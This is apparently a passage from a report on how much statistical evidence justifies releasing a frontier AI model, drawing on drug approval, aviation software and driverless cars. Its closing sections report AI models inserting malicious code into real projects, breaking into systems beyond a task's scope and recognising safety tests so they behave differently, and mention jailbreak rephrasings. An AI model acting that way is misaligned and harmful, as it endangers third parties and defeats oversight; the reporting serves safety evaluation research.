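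Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence. For example, a worried evaluator might assume that any unsafe model would show the dangerous capability in 5% of tests. Under that assumption, 300 clean tests would cut the odds that the model is unsafe about a millionfold, and the model would pass easily. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior is conservative only in relation to a particular claim and set of observations.

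Assuming the worst case when prior beliefs are only partly specified can greatly increase the testing required. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many times software must run without failure before an assessor can be 99% confident that its next 46 runs will succeed. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 runs are enough. If the assessor specifies only how much of that prior's probability lies in each of three ranges, the worst case can require 46,861 runs. One failure raises the two figures to 9,229 and 52,320. With some partial priors, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

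Strong prior evidence reduces the amount of testing needed. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high prior confidence in a self-driving car could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. Zhao and colleagues would base that confidence partly on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults. They would also count simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them separately. The filters around a frontier model are often machine-learning systems themselves, so they provide a weaker basis for prior confidence. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of extremely high reliability depend heavily on the partial prior, so that prior still needs to be justified.

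### Why one error rate cannot suit every sample size

The pass marks in the previous section kept the chance of clearing a model at the 1% limit to about 5%, whatever the number of tests, but the strength of the evidence behind a pass still varies widely. With 299 tests and no hits, the result favours a hit rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 4.5 to 1. With 10,000 tests and 83 hits, the model also passes, yet the result favours the 1% rate by about 1,900 to 1, because 83 is closer to the 100 or so hits expected at that rate than to the 50 or so expected at 0.5%.

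Lyons gives a similar example from physics. An experiment records 10 events where the established theory predicts 1 and a new theory predicts 10. A run ten times as long records 31 events, where the established theory predicts 10 and the new theory predicts 100. Both results are about equally improbable under the established theory, at just over five sigma. The short run favours the new theory by more than a million to one, while the long run favours the established theory by about a hundred million to one.

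The classic version of this conflict is Lindley's paradox. A result is significant at the 5% level if results at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when the tested hypothesis is true. In *A Statistical Paradox*, Lindley (1957) considered the hypothesis that a quantity has one exact value, such as zero. He gave this hypothesis a prior probability of 50% and spread the rest evenly over other values. A result that is just significant lowers that probability to about 16% in a sample of 10, leaves it at 50% in a sample of 300, and raises it to 95% in a sample of 100,000. This happens because smaller deviations count as significant in larger samples, and a tiny deviation fits the exact value better than it fits most of the alternatives.

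*What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (Lovric, 2025) distinguishes the paradox from a problem that the statistician Bartlett pointed out in 1957. Bartlett kept the data fixed and made the alternatives vaguer, which also pushes the probability of the exact value towards 100%. The evaluator who assumed a 5% hit rate made a related mistake, because an alternative that predicts the data badly makes the competing hypothesis look more probable.

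Lindley's paradox does not apply directly to most safety tests. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that choosing between two exact values, as in Lyons's example, is a different problem, and that a physicist whose data fit neither value would question both. The 83 hits are a reason to do the same here. The estimated rate is about 0.83%, which is acceptable if any rate below 1% is. A developer who calls 0.5% acceptable and 1% unsafe has not decided what to do about the rates in between. Lovric's remedy for the paradox is to test ranges instead of exact values, with a boundary set by the smallest difference that matters in practice.

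Lindley cites calculations by the statistician Pearson showing that the significance level has to change with the sample size if the losses and priors stay the same. Lyons agrees that the cut-off should become stricter as data accumulate, but sees no obvious way to implement this. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) objects that the usual approach offers no working principle for choosing the level at each sample size. For a choice between two exact values, Cousins describes minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, but this method fails when the alternatives can lie arbitrarily close to the value under test.

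The expected-loss rule does this weighting. The table applies it with L = 100, even prior odds and hit rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Tests | Most hits allowed | Chance of releasing the unsafe model | Chance of withholding the acceptable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | none exists | 0% | 100% |
| 915 | 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 0.2% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 65 | 0.01% | 2% |

Every row requires the same hundredfold shift in the odds. As the amount of data grows, the chance of a false clearance rises and then falls. It rises at first because it is worth accepting a few more false clearances to avoid many false alarms, and it falls once the developer has enough data to make both errors rare.

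Using a fixed 5% pass mark here is worse than releasing nothing and running no tests. Holding every model back gives an expected loss of 0.5 units, while applying the 5% pass mark gives about 2.9 with 299 tests and about 2.3 with 10,000. With 10,000 tests and the 65-hit mark, the expected loss is below 0.02.

A likelihood ratio also remains valid when testers look at the results early. Lindley observed that someone who keeps sampling until a result reaches 5% significance will eventually succeed even if there is no effect, but that the Bayesian calculation does not depend on when they stop. If a model's true hit rate is 1%, the chance that its test results will ever favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 100 is at most 1%, however long testing continues. This guarantee no longer holds if the developer leaves out unfavourable results.

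### Error rates chosen by cost

In drug approval, error rates can be set according to the harm that errors cause. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compare the usual 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug with the chance that would minimise expected harm to patients. The harm-minimising chance is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

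Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They assume that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless and have side effects. They measure the severity of a disease by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of treatment 0.07. The harm from a wrong approval is therefore about 0.1 times the harm from a wrong refusal for pancreatic cancer, and about 1.4 times for prostate cancer.

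The loss ratio for a dangerous AI model would presumably be much higher than either, so the same reasoning would lead to a stricter error rate. But Montazerhodjat and Lo took their costs from national health statistics, and no comparable figures exist for catastrophic misuse of AI. They also used the same figure for side effects in every disease.

The method can also start from an approval threshold and calculate the costs that would make it the best choice. A developer who starts from even odds and releases after 299 clean tests is acting as if a false clearance were at most 4.5 times as costly as a false alarm, a ratio few developers would defend if the risk were that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

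### What the chance of another test is worth

Besides releasing the model or holding it back, the developer can often run another test. Suppose L is 100 and a new test costs 0.1 units, including the delay. The test catches 90% of unsafe models and never raises a false alarm. If the developer releases after a clean result, its expected loss is 0.1 for the test plus 100 × 0.1 × r for the unsafe models the test misses, or 0.1 + 10r.

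Releasing immediately costs 100r, which is less than the cost of testing first only if r is below 0.1/90, or about 0.11%. Without the test, the developer could release at any risk up to 0.99%. The option to test makes the limit for immediate release about nine times stricter, although the costs of the two mistakes have not changed.

| Probability that the model is unsafe | Release now | Hold back | Test, then decide |
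|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 20.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The test is worth running when the risk is between about 0.11% and 8.2%. Above that range, a clean result would too seldom justify the test's cost. The range therefore includes some models that the developer would otherwise have withheld. For example, a clean result lowers a 5% risk to about 0.5%, and the developer can then release the model if no further test is available. If a second test could catch 90% of the unsafe models that the first one missed, the developer should run that too.

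This is a sound reason for a stricter bar when data are thin, but only if the developer can still collect useful data. The developer who started from odds of 1 to 50 and reached a risk of 0.44% should not release yet if it could still run a test like this one, but 0.44% is low enough if it has already run every useful test. A test that caught only 10% of unsafe models wouldn't change the limit, because at the same price it would not be worth running at any level of risk.

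Particle physics adopted its five-sigma convention partly for this reason. Cousins recounts that in 1968 the physicist Rosenfeld advised experimenters that a weaker signal called only for repeating the experiment. But delay also causes harm. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, each extra patient in a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone, and the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

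### Unlimited losses, irreversible harm and developers who do not look

If a false clearance could cause unlimited harm, L is infinite, the tolerated risk is zero and no test result would permit release. If holding a model back could also carry some small chance of unlimited harm, for instance because a less careful company might take the lead, L has no definite value. A very large but finite L is easier to work with. At L = 1,000,000 and even prior odds, a developer needs about 2,750 clean tests to distinguish a 1% hit rate from 0.5%. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it needs about 276,000, well above the ceiling of 100,000 that Kaur assumes.

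A developer that cannot settle on a value for L can report the highest value at which its results would permit release. Starting from even odds, that value is about 4.5 after 300 clean tests and about 24,000 after 2,000. Readers can then judge whether the true ratio might be higher. The calculation still depends on the prior and on the hit rates the developer chose to compare.

A developer can tolerate more risk if it can withdraw the model after release. If withdrawing it in time would prevent 90% of the harm, the loss ratio falls from 100 to 10, and the tolerated risk rises to about 9%. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer withdraw the model or act on later evidence, whereas one that waits can still release next month. The rule for a single release also ignores how risks add up. If a developer releases 20 models, each with an independent 1% risk of being unsafe, the chance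 that at least one is unsafe is 18%, which matters more when the harm is irreversible.

The simple rule also gives some developers a reason not to test. A developer that believes the risk is 0.5% can release without testing, because it tolerates a risk of up to 0.99%. Accounting for the value of further testing corrects this in principle, since the test in the example would cut the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.15. But that calculation includes harm to everyone. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe release, its private loss ratio is 10, and its own expected loss is lower if it releases immediately than if it tests whenever the risk is below about 1.1%. Capping the risk at release would not by itself change this decision, so a regulator would have to require the test or make the developer pay for more of the harm.

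## How drug regulators and safety engineers decide with little data

Drug regulators and safety engineers have long had to decide with less data than they would like. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug after one small trial if the disease affects only a few hundred people. For computers that control aircraft, engineers set a failure-rate limit too low to confirm with any feasible amount of testing. The reasons each field adopted its practice determine which one suits a frontier model.

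### Approving a drug for a few hundred patients

US law requires a drug's maker to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Companies have traditionally done this with two or more controlled trials, often comparing the drug with a placebo. The FDA accepts that this is often not feasible for rare diseases. In September 2025 it announced a new review process, set out in its *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)*.

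For some drugs that treat very rare genetic diseases, the FDA expects that one well-controlled study will generally be enough, even if every patient in it receives the drug, provided that other evidence strongly supports the result. That evidence can include the drug's measured effect on the disease process, laboratory models, case reports, and records of how the disease progresses in untreated patients. To qualify, a drug must correct a known genetic defect or replace a protein that patients lack because of the defect. The disease must generally affect fewer than 1,000 people in the United States and lead quickly to serious disability or death, and patients must have no adequate alternative. The company must apply before its main trial starts and agree with reviewers on which evidence will count, though this agreement does not guarantee approval.

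The legal standard has not changed. According to the law firm Cooley's *The Correct Clinical Study for Ultra Rare Diseases Involving Genetic Defects* (2025), the FDA has long had this flexibility, and the announcement adds detail about the acceptable kinds of evidence. FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary and Center Directors Tidmarsh and Prasad Announce 2 New Programs* (2025) describes the underlying idea as using biological plausibility to reduce the evidence required. The two accounts are compatible because a drug can meet the same standard with less trial evidence if doctors already have good reason to expect it to work, which they do when they understand how a defect causes a disease and how the drug corrects it. Similarly, the developer in the opening example needed fewer clean tests for a small update than for a new model.

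A small trial can also be strong evidence by itself. Suppose that 5% of untreated patients stay stable for a year, but 5 out of 10 treated patients do. If the drug did nothing, a result at least this good would occur only about once in 16,000 trials. The weak point in this calculation is the assumed 5% rate. If 30% of patients healthy enough to join a trial would have stayed stable without the drug, a result at least this good would occur by chance in 15% of trials.

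Testing a drug on ten patients reveals far less about whether it has rare, serious side effects than about whether it works. If none of the ten has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The FDA's flexibility applies to evidence that a drug works.

The FDA may require further data after approving a drug through the new process. For decades, it has required companies to run follow-up trials to confirm the benefit of drugs approved through a separate route called accelerated approval. It approves these drugs based on their effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

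Early approvals sometimes turn out to be wrong. In September 2022, the FDA approved Relyvrio for the fatal nerve disease ALS after a single trial of 137 patients. Its outside advisers had voted 6 to 4 in March that the evidence was insufficient, but they supported the drug at a second meeting. The maker, Amylyx, promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. In March 2024, that trial of 664 patients found no benefit, and Amylyx announced the withdrawal a month later.

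Correcting an approval based on limited data can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 after a trial of 463 women. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

Critics of flexible approval argue that patients can spend years taking a drug that doesn't work, while bearing its side effects and cost. Approval can also make better evidence harder to get, because fewer patients will risk receiving a placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor. The case for flexibility is that most people with ALS die within a few years of diagnosis. If Relyvrio had worked, waiting for the larger trial would have denied it to many people who died before the result. The error rates in the previous section, which tolerate more wrong approvals for deadlier diseases, rest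 on the same reasoning.

### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask whether anyone could show that software meets such a target. They consider the figure reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day for 30 years, accumulates about 110 million hours, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet. Each aircraft has many such systems.

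By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one test unit, or 342 years for a thousand units running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation for a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If the software just met that target, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before one failed, and testers can seldom afford more than ten copies.

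Littlewood and Strigini also considered an assessor who starts with no useful beliefs about the software. If the software has run for some period without failing, the assessor should give it an even chance of running for the same period again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another billion hours without one is about one in a million. An assessor who starts with confidence in the software can reach a stronger conclusion, but nearly all of the support for that conclusion comes from the starting belief.

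Engineers have tried several ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as bugs are removed. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target with 23 bugs removed. But the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

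Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be nearly a million times higher. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one team is often hard for the others too.

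Good development methods and mathematical proofs also have limits. A method's past successes, like a developer's record of safe releases, are weak evidence that the next system will succeed. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of success. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the real world wrongly.

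The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini examined therefore set no numerical limit on software errors. They call for good design practice and thorough documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far too weak to support the original target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* finds a similar tension in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

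As one alternative, Littlewood and Strigini discuss designing the whole system to depend less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. So if a reactor's protection has to fail less than once in ten million demands, separate equipment must cover all but one in a thousand of the software's failures. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend using simple designs that differ little from trusted ones and keeping safety functions separate so that engineers can analyse those functions in isolation.

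Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their main message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to trust the simulator and the program that checked the answers. When the evidence for a system falls short, its owners can deploy it with limited confidence, keep it out of use, or openly adopt a less strict requirement. They regard relaxing the requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

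They also recommend distinguishing evidence that software seldom fails from evidence that it contains no dangerous fault at all. The distinction matters for systems with long lives, because even a small hourly failure rate adds up to a large risk over enough hours. If engineers are instead 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, the chance that such a fault ever causes a failure is at most 1%, however long the program runs. But engineers' confidence can be misplaced. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that the expensive analyses used to show that accidents are unlikely enough are "so often wrong".

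### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars pose the same statistical problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. It also calculated how far a fleet that was 20% safer would have to drive to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement at the same confidence level. Driverless cars have since gathered a great deal of evidence on public roads.

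| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not show whether the cars were safe before release. They recommended simulation and other tests, followed by pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives, though they expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

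Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate in the table, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so the record is still too short to measure a modest difference in deaths. Showing a 20% lower death rate would take about 40 times as many miles.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers across five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general finding. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

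Waymo could not have had this evidence before it put driverless cars on the road. The company says it uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready, and afterwards checks that judgement against the driving record.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* how a safety case for a machine-learning component can combine tests with evidence about its use. In their example, a detector may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without warning the car. The researchers assume that the detector always fails where the tests do not apply, for instance after the car crosses a border. If the car drives in such places 0.05% of the time, the tests must show a miss rate of about 0.15% or less. If it drove there more than 0.2% of the time, no number of test images would be enough, and the developer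 would need another safeguard, such as a monitor that warns the car when the detector is unsure.

### Why the fields differ

Regulators may approve a drug on one small trial, while engineers keep to a target they cannot test. This is partly because data is scarce and partly because what happens after a wrong decision differs between the two fields.

| | Drug for a rare, fatal disease | Flight-control software | Driverless taxis |
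|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The patients who take it | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | Passengers and other road users |
| Do they consent | Yes, or their parents do | Passengers accept flying in general, but cannot judge the software | Passengers do, but other road users do not |
| Does withholding also kill | Yes, if the drug works | Seldom, because older aircraft can keep flying | Yes, if the cars are safer than human drivers |
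| Can anyone stop the harm once it appears | Usually, by stopping treatment, but not after a permanent gene therapy | Not during the flight, although regulators can ground the fleet | Not during the crash, although the company can withdraw the fleet |
| Can later data correct the decision | Yes, but sometimes only after years | Too slowly, because one failure may be a disaster | Quickly for injuries and slowly for deaths |

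The number of people exposed also matters. An unsafe drug for a disease with 500 patients can harm at most those 500, who already face disability or death without treatment. The FDA's flexibility suits cases with limited exposure, consent and urgent need. The strict aviation target suits systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, when those people lose little by waiting for a better design.

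Driverless taxis meet enough of these conditions to justify a gradual release. Minor crashes are frequent enough to reveal many problems before a large fleet is on the road. Other road users still bear a risk they did not accept, which is a reason to start with few cars and require good evidence before adding more.

### Which conditions hold for a frontier model

Withholding a frontier model, like withholding a new medicine, can do harm, for instance by delaying medical research. Like patients, users also choose the product, at least when the model is not built into a service they already depend on. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it within hours of finding a problem, whereas the ALS drug Relyvrio stayed on the market for about 18 months.

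But the people who would suffer most from a dangerous capability are often not users. The victims of an engineered disease or an attack on a hospital's computers would not have agreed to the release. If a release is delayed, most users can keep using the previous model and miss only the improvement, whereas a patient who qualifies for the FDA's process has no adequate treatment. Developers also have no equivalent of the known genetic defect, because they cannot yet explain a model's behaviour well enough to predict which harmful capabilities it will have.

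The FDA accepts less trial data about whether a drug has the benefit its maker intended, whereas a developer that releases a model after a few clean tests accepts less data about whether the model could cause severe harm.

The comparison with aircraft fits rare, severe dangers better because other people bear the harm, it may be irreversible, and a widely used model will face far more attempts than any test can include. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a small test can show about repeated attempts. In their example, an AI agent must complete four steps to do something dangerous, and it fails all ten of its tests at each step. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the developer can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%, but only for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent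 keeps its progress after a failure, the limit falls to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the tests, which the tests cannot confirm.

The main objection to treating a model like flight software is that developers cannot supply the design evidence that engineers use in place of testing. Nobody can write a complete specification of how a general-purpose model should behave, and a model with billions of numerical parameters is far from simple. A new model may also differ from its predecessor in ways its developer did not plan. A strict numerical target could therefore lead to the outcome that Littlewood and Strigini criticised in aviation, where the target formally remains but approval rests on evidence that cannot show that it has been met. Models also face attackers who search for inputs that make them fail, which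 flight software seldom does.

Developers can still borrow the nuclear industry's approach of relying only partly on the component it understands least. A developer might assume that its tests and filters will miss some dangerous requests and rely partly on barriers outside the model, such as DNA suppliers that screen their orders. Separate barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. Several AI filters trained on similar data may miss the same request, just as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs.

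A gradual release, like that of driverless taxis, suits harms that are frequent and limited. If an agent sometimes deletes files without permission, a developer can offer it to a few users, measure how often this happens and fix the problem before expanding access. A developer would learn little this way about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Months without an attack may only mean that nobody capable of one has tried, and the first clear evidence of the danger could be an attack.

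These conditions can therefore differ between two risks from the same model. A developer could reasonably require evidence about the risk from biological weapons before giving anyone outside the company access, then learn from early users how often the agent deletes files.

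## How flaws in the data change what a good result is worth

The calculations for clean results assumed that the tests were independent, resembled real use and could reveal what the model can do. Tests of frontier models seldom meet all three conditions. How much a flaw weakens a good result depends largely on whether further tests would repeat it.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Test writers often produce many variations of one template, and a model tends to treat them alike. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI tests:

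design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of variations, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 1, every prompt in a family gives the same result. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It estimates how many independent prompts would carry the same amount of information.

If a set of 520 prompts consists of families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the set counts as about 153 independent prompts. A clean result then supports an upper bound of 1.9% on the hit rate, compared with 0.57% if all 520 were independent.

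Kaur warns that this is only approximate, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no hits. A sounder method, the beta-binomial model, lets the hit rate vary from family to family. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.2%. An AI model with a 1% hit rate would produce no hits on the 520 prompts about 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent.

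More prompts help mainly if they come from new families. Four times as many families would raise the effective sample size from 153 to 612, while four times as many variations of the existing templates would raise it only to 191. Adding still more variations could not raise it past about 208.

A developer can estimate the correlation by checking whether hits cluster in certain families, but a clean run has no hits. The developer then has to estimate the correlation from another model that does produce hits, or assume a cautious value.

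Testers can also overstate their sample by counting the wrong thing. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's definition. The Claude 2 model card has a related problem. It reports 4 harmful results from 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If it counted a prompt whenever at least one response was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, so they would experience the per-response rate, which the card doesn't give enough information to calculate exactly.

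### Tests that do not resemble real use

A clean result puts an upper limit on the hit rate for requests like those in the test. Kaur shows that it puts no limit on the hit rate in real use unless the developer assumes something about how the test requests relate to real ones. For example, a model that misbehaves only in tasks lasting hours will pass every test that lasts a few minutes, even if nearly all real tasks last hours.

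One possible linking assumption is that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the tests. The real hit rate is then at most ten times the test rate, so 520 independent clean tests support a bound of 5.7%, and more clean tests would lower it. Another is that the tests cover all but 2% of real use. If the model might always misbehave in that 2%, the bound can never fall below 2%, just as no number of test images could show that the stop-sign detector was safe on roads where the tests did not apply. Clean results cannot show that either assumption is true.

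Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where higher means more similar, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A second method, which used a neural network to compare the texts, gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so a model that passes both has still been tested on little that resembles ordinary use.

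Some difference is expected because the benchmarks' designers wanted requests that ordinary users rarely make. The comparison does not show whether the prompts resemble those of real attackers, which matters more for catastrophic misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

A test can also cover the right subject in the wrong form. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing its hacking skills. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The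 more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A test of direct questions would have given a reassuring result.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In replays of one attack by Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A short test would mostly measure the 90% rate.

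### Tests too weak to bring out the capability

Testers who lack the right prompts, tools or time underestimate what a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% with better tools was a large example. A smaller one comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who used 100 simulated hacking challenges to check whether models would attack people outside the exercise. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, but it often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the rate might have been higher in longer runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never got as far as delivery. In its written reasoning, it mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason for stopping, so the result might have been different if the attack had been easier.

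Suppose the testers' methods bring out a capability only a tenth as often as a skilled attacker's would. After 299 tests without a hit, the testers' hit rate is below 1%, but the attacker's could be almost 10%. More tests without a hit would lower both figures, but the testers can calculate the attacker's only if they know how much weaker their own methods are. They could measure this with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If their methods never bring out the capability, no number of tests without a hit can show whether an attacker could.

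Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a theoretical model to show how weak testing affects estimates of danger as AI improves. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe one detected so far as the estimate. They assume that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can never be above the true level. The sensitivity of the tests at each level determines how far below it is likely to be:

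probability that the estimate is at or below y = exp(−S)

S is the sensitivity added up over all levels between y and the true level. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate settles, on average, 1/k below the true level.

In one example, danger rises one level per step on a scale from 0 to 10, and policymakers want to know when it passes level 5. With sensitive tests, they find out half a step late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they find out about one and a half steps late, if at all. Bova and colleagues then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 for levels above 6, as might happen if evaluators could not afford to build harder tests. The table applies their formula to each case.

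| Tests | Chance of never detecting that danger has passed level 5 | Average underestimate when danger reaches level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | under 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| A quarter as sensitive at every level | 8% | 2.0 levels |
| Sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | 9% | 3.6 levels |
| A quarter as sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | 41% | 4.6 levels |

The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers do not fall neatly on one scale. But the model shows how tests that once tracked danger well can fall behind it even if the tests don't change. Repeating the old tests would not help, because the model assumes they would give the same results. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

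### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is saturated when nearly every new model gets the same result on it. On a saturated test of a dangerous skill, nearly every new model succeeds. Success still shows that a model can do the task, but models that could not help with a real attack can do it too.

Kaur's likelihood ratio measures how much evidence is lost. If unsafe models succeed 90% of the time and safe ones 10%, a single success raises the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. If safe models instead succeed 85% of the time, a success raises those odds by only 6%. If both succeed 90% of the time, neither a success nor a failure is evidence about whether the model is safe, however often testers repeat the test.

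More tests can help in principle as long as safe models pass more often than unsafe ones. To shift the odds a hundredfold towards safety, a safe model would typically need about three tests if safe models passed 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, but about 380 if unsafe ones passed 85% of the time. In practice, other errors, such as a grader being slightly more lenient with one model, could easily hide a difference of five percentage points. The developer then needs harder tests or other evidence, such as Anthropic's survey of its own staff.

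Benchmarks of harmful requests saturate when every model refuses nearly every prompt. Kaur attributes this to publishing the prompts, which lets models learn the wording. Attackers have got round such refusals by putting requests in the past tense, translating them or encoding them. A model's refusal of the published prompts is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse the same requests in another form.

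Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, whereas a saturated test of dangerous skills more often leaves a developer unable to use the test to clear a safe model.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell a test from real use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answer the testers want and behave differently with real users. Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that it is a test.

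AISI has found similar problems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models could distinguish tests from real use. In the later hacking study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

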